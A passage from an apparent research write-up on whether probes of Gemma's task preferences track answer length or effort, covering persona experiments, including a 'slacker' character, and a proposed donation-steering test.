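The best evidence against a pure length signal comes from tests that kept the task fixed and changed the model's assumed tastes. In one, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography for the character it was to play and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks when the character liked something and when it disliked the same thing. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the interest had the largest gain of all 50. Making a character fascinated by talks about AI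 hardly changes the likely length of the answer, so the probe must also be tracking something else.

Gemma's ordinary choices also don't seem to minimise effort. Its highest-rated tasks included writing an engaging introduction for a story and a detailed comic tale set in a television series' world, while its lowest-rated tasks were harmful requests that it could have refused in a sentence. A preference for long answers could contribute to this pattern, and so could safety training.

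One character in the study gives a more direct view of effort. The researchers prompted Gemma to play a "slacker" who picks whatever it can finish faster with less thought. Its favourites included a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. A probe trained on the slacker's choices predicted them more accurately than any other character's probe predicted that character's choices, but it was the worst at predicting the other characters' choices. The probe's direction was also almost at right angles to those of all the other probes.

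This could mean that Gemma represents a task's ease separately from what its other characters like about tasks. If so, brevity would look more like a separate influence on choice than part of a general assessment. But Gilg and colleagues caution that probes at right angles can still detect equivalent features. The prompt also describes the slacker role in detail, and the slacker's taste for short tasks may work differently from a tendency learned in training.

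Researchers could use the donation test to examine length directly. They could show Gemma the same copying task at 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens and check whether the score from the ordinary assistant's probe falls as the task grows. They could then steer the model while it chooses between donations and estimate *v* and λ again. If steering on the description of a donation changed *v* and steering on the description of the work changed λ, that would suggest that Gemma weighs outcomes and length on a common scale. If the probe's score did not change with length but the model still avoided long tasks, the aversion would probably come from a mechanism the probe does not measure.
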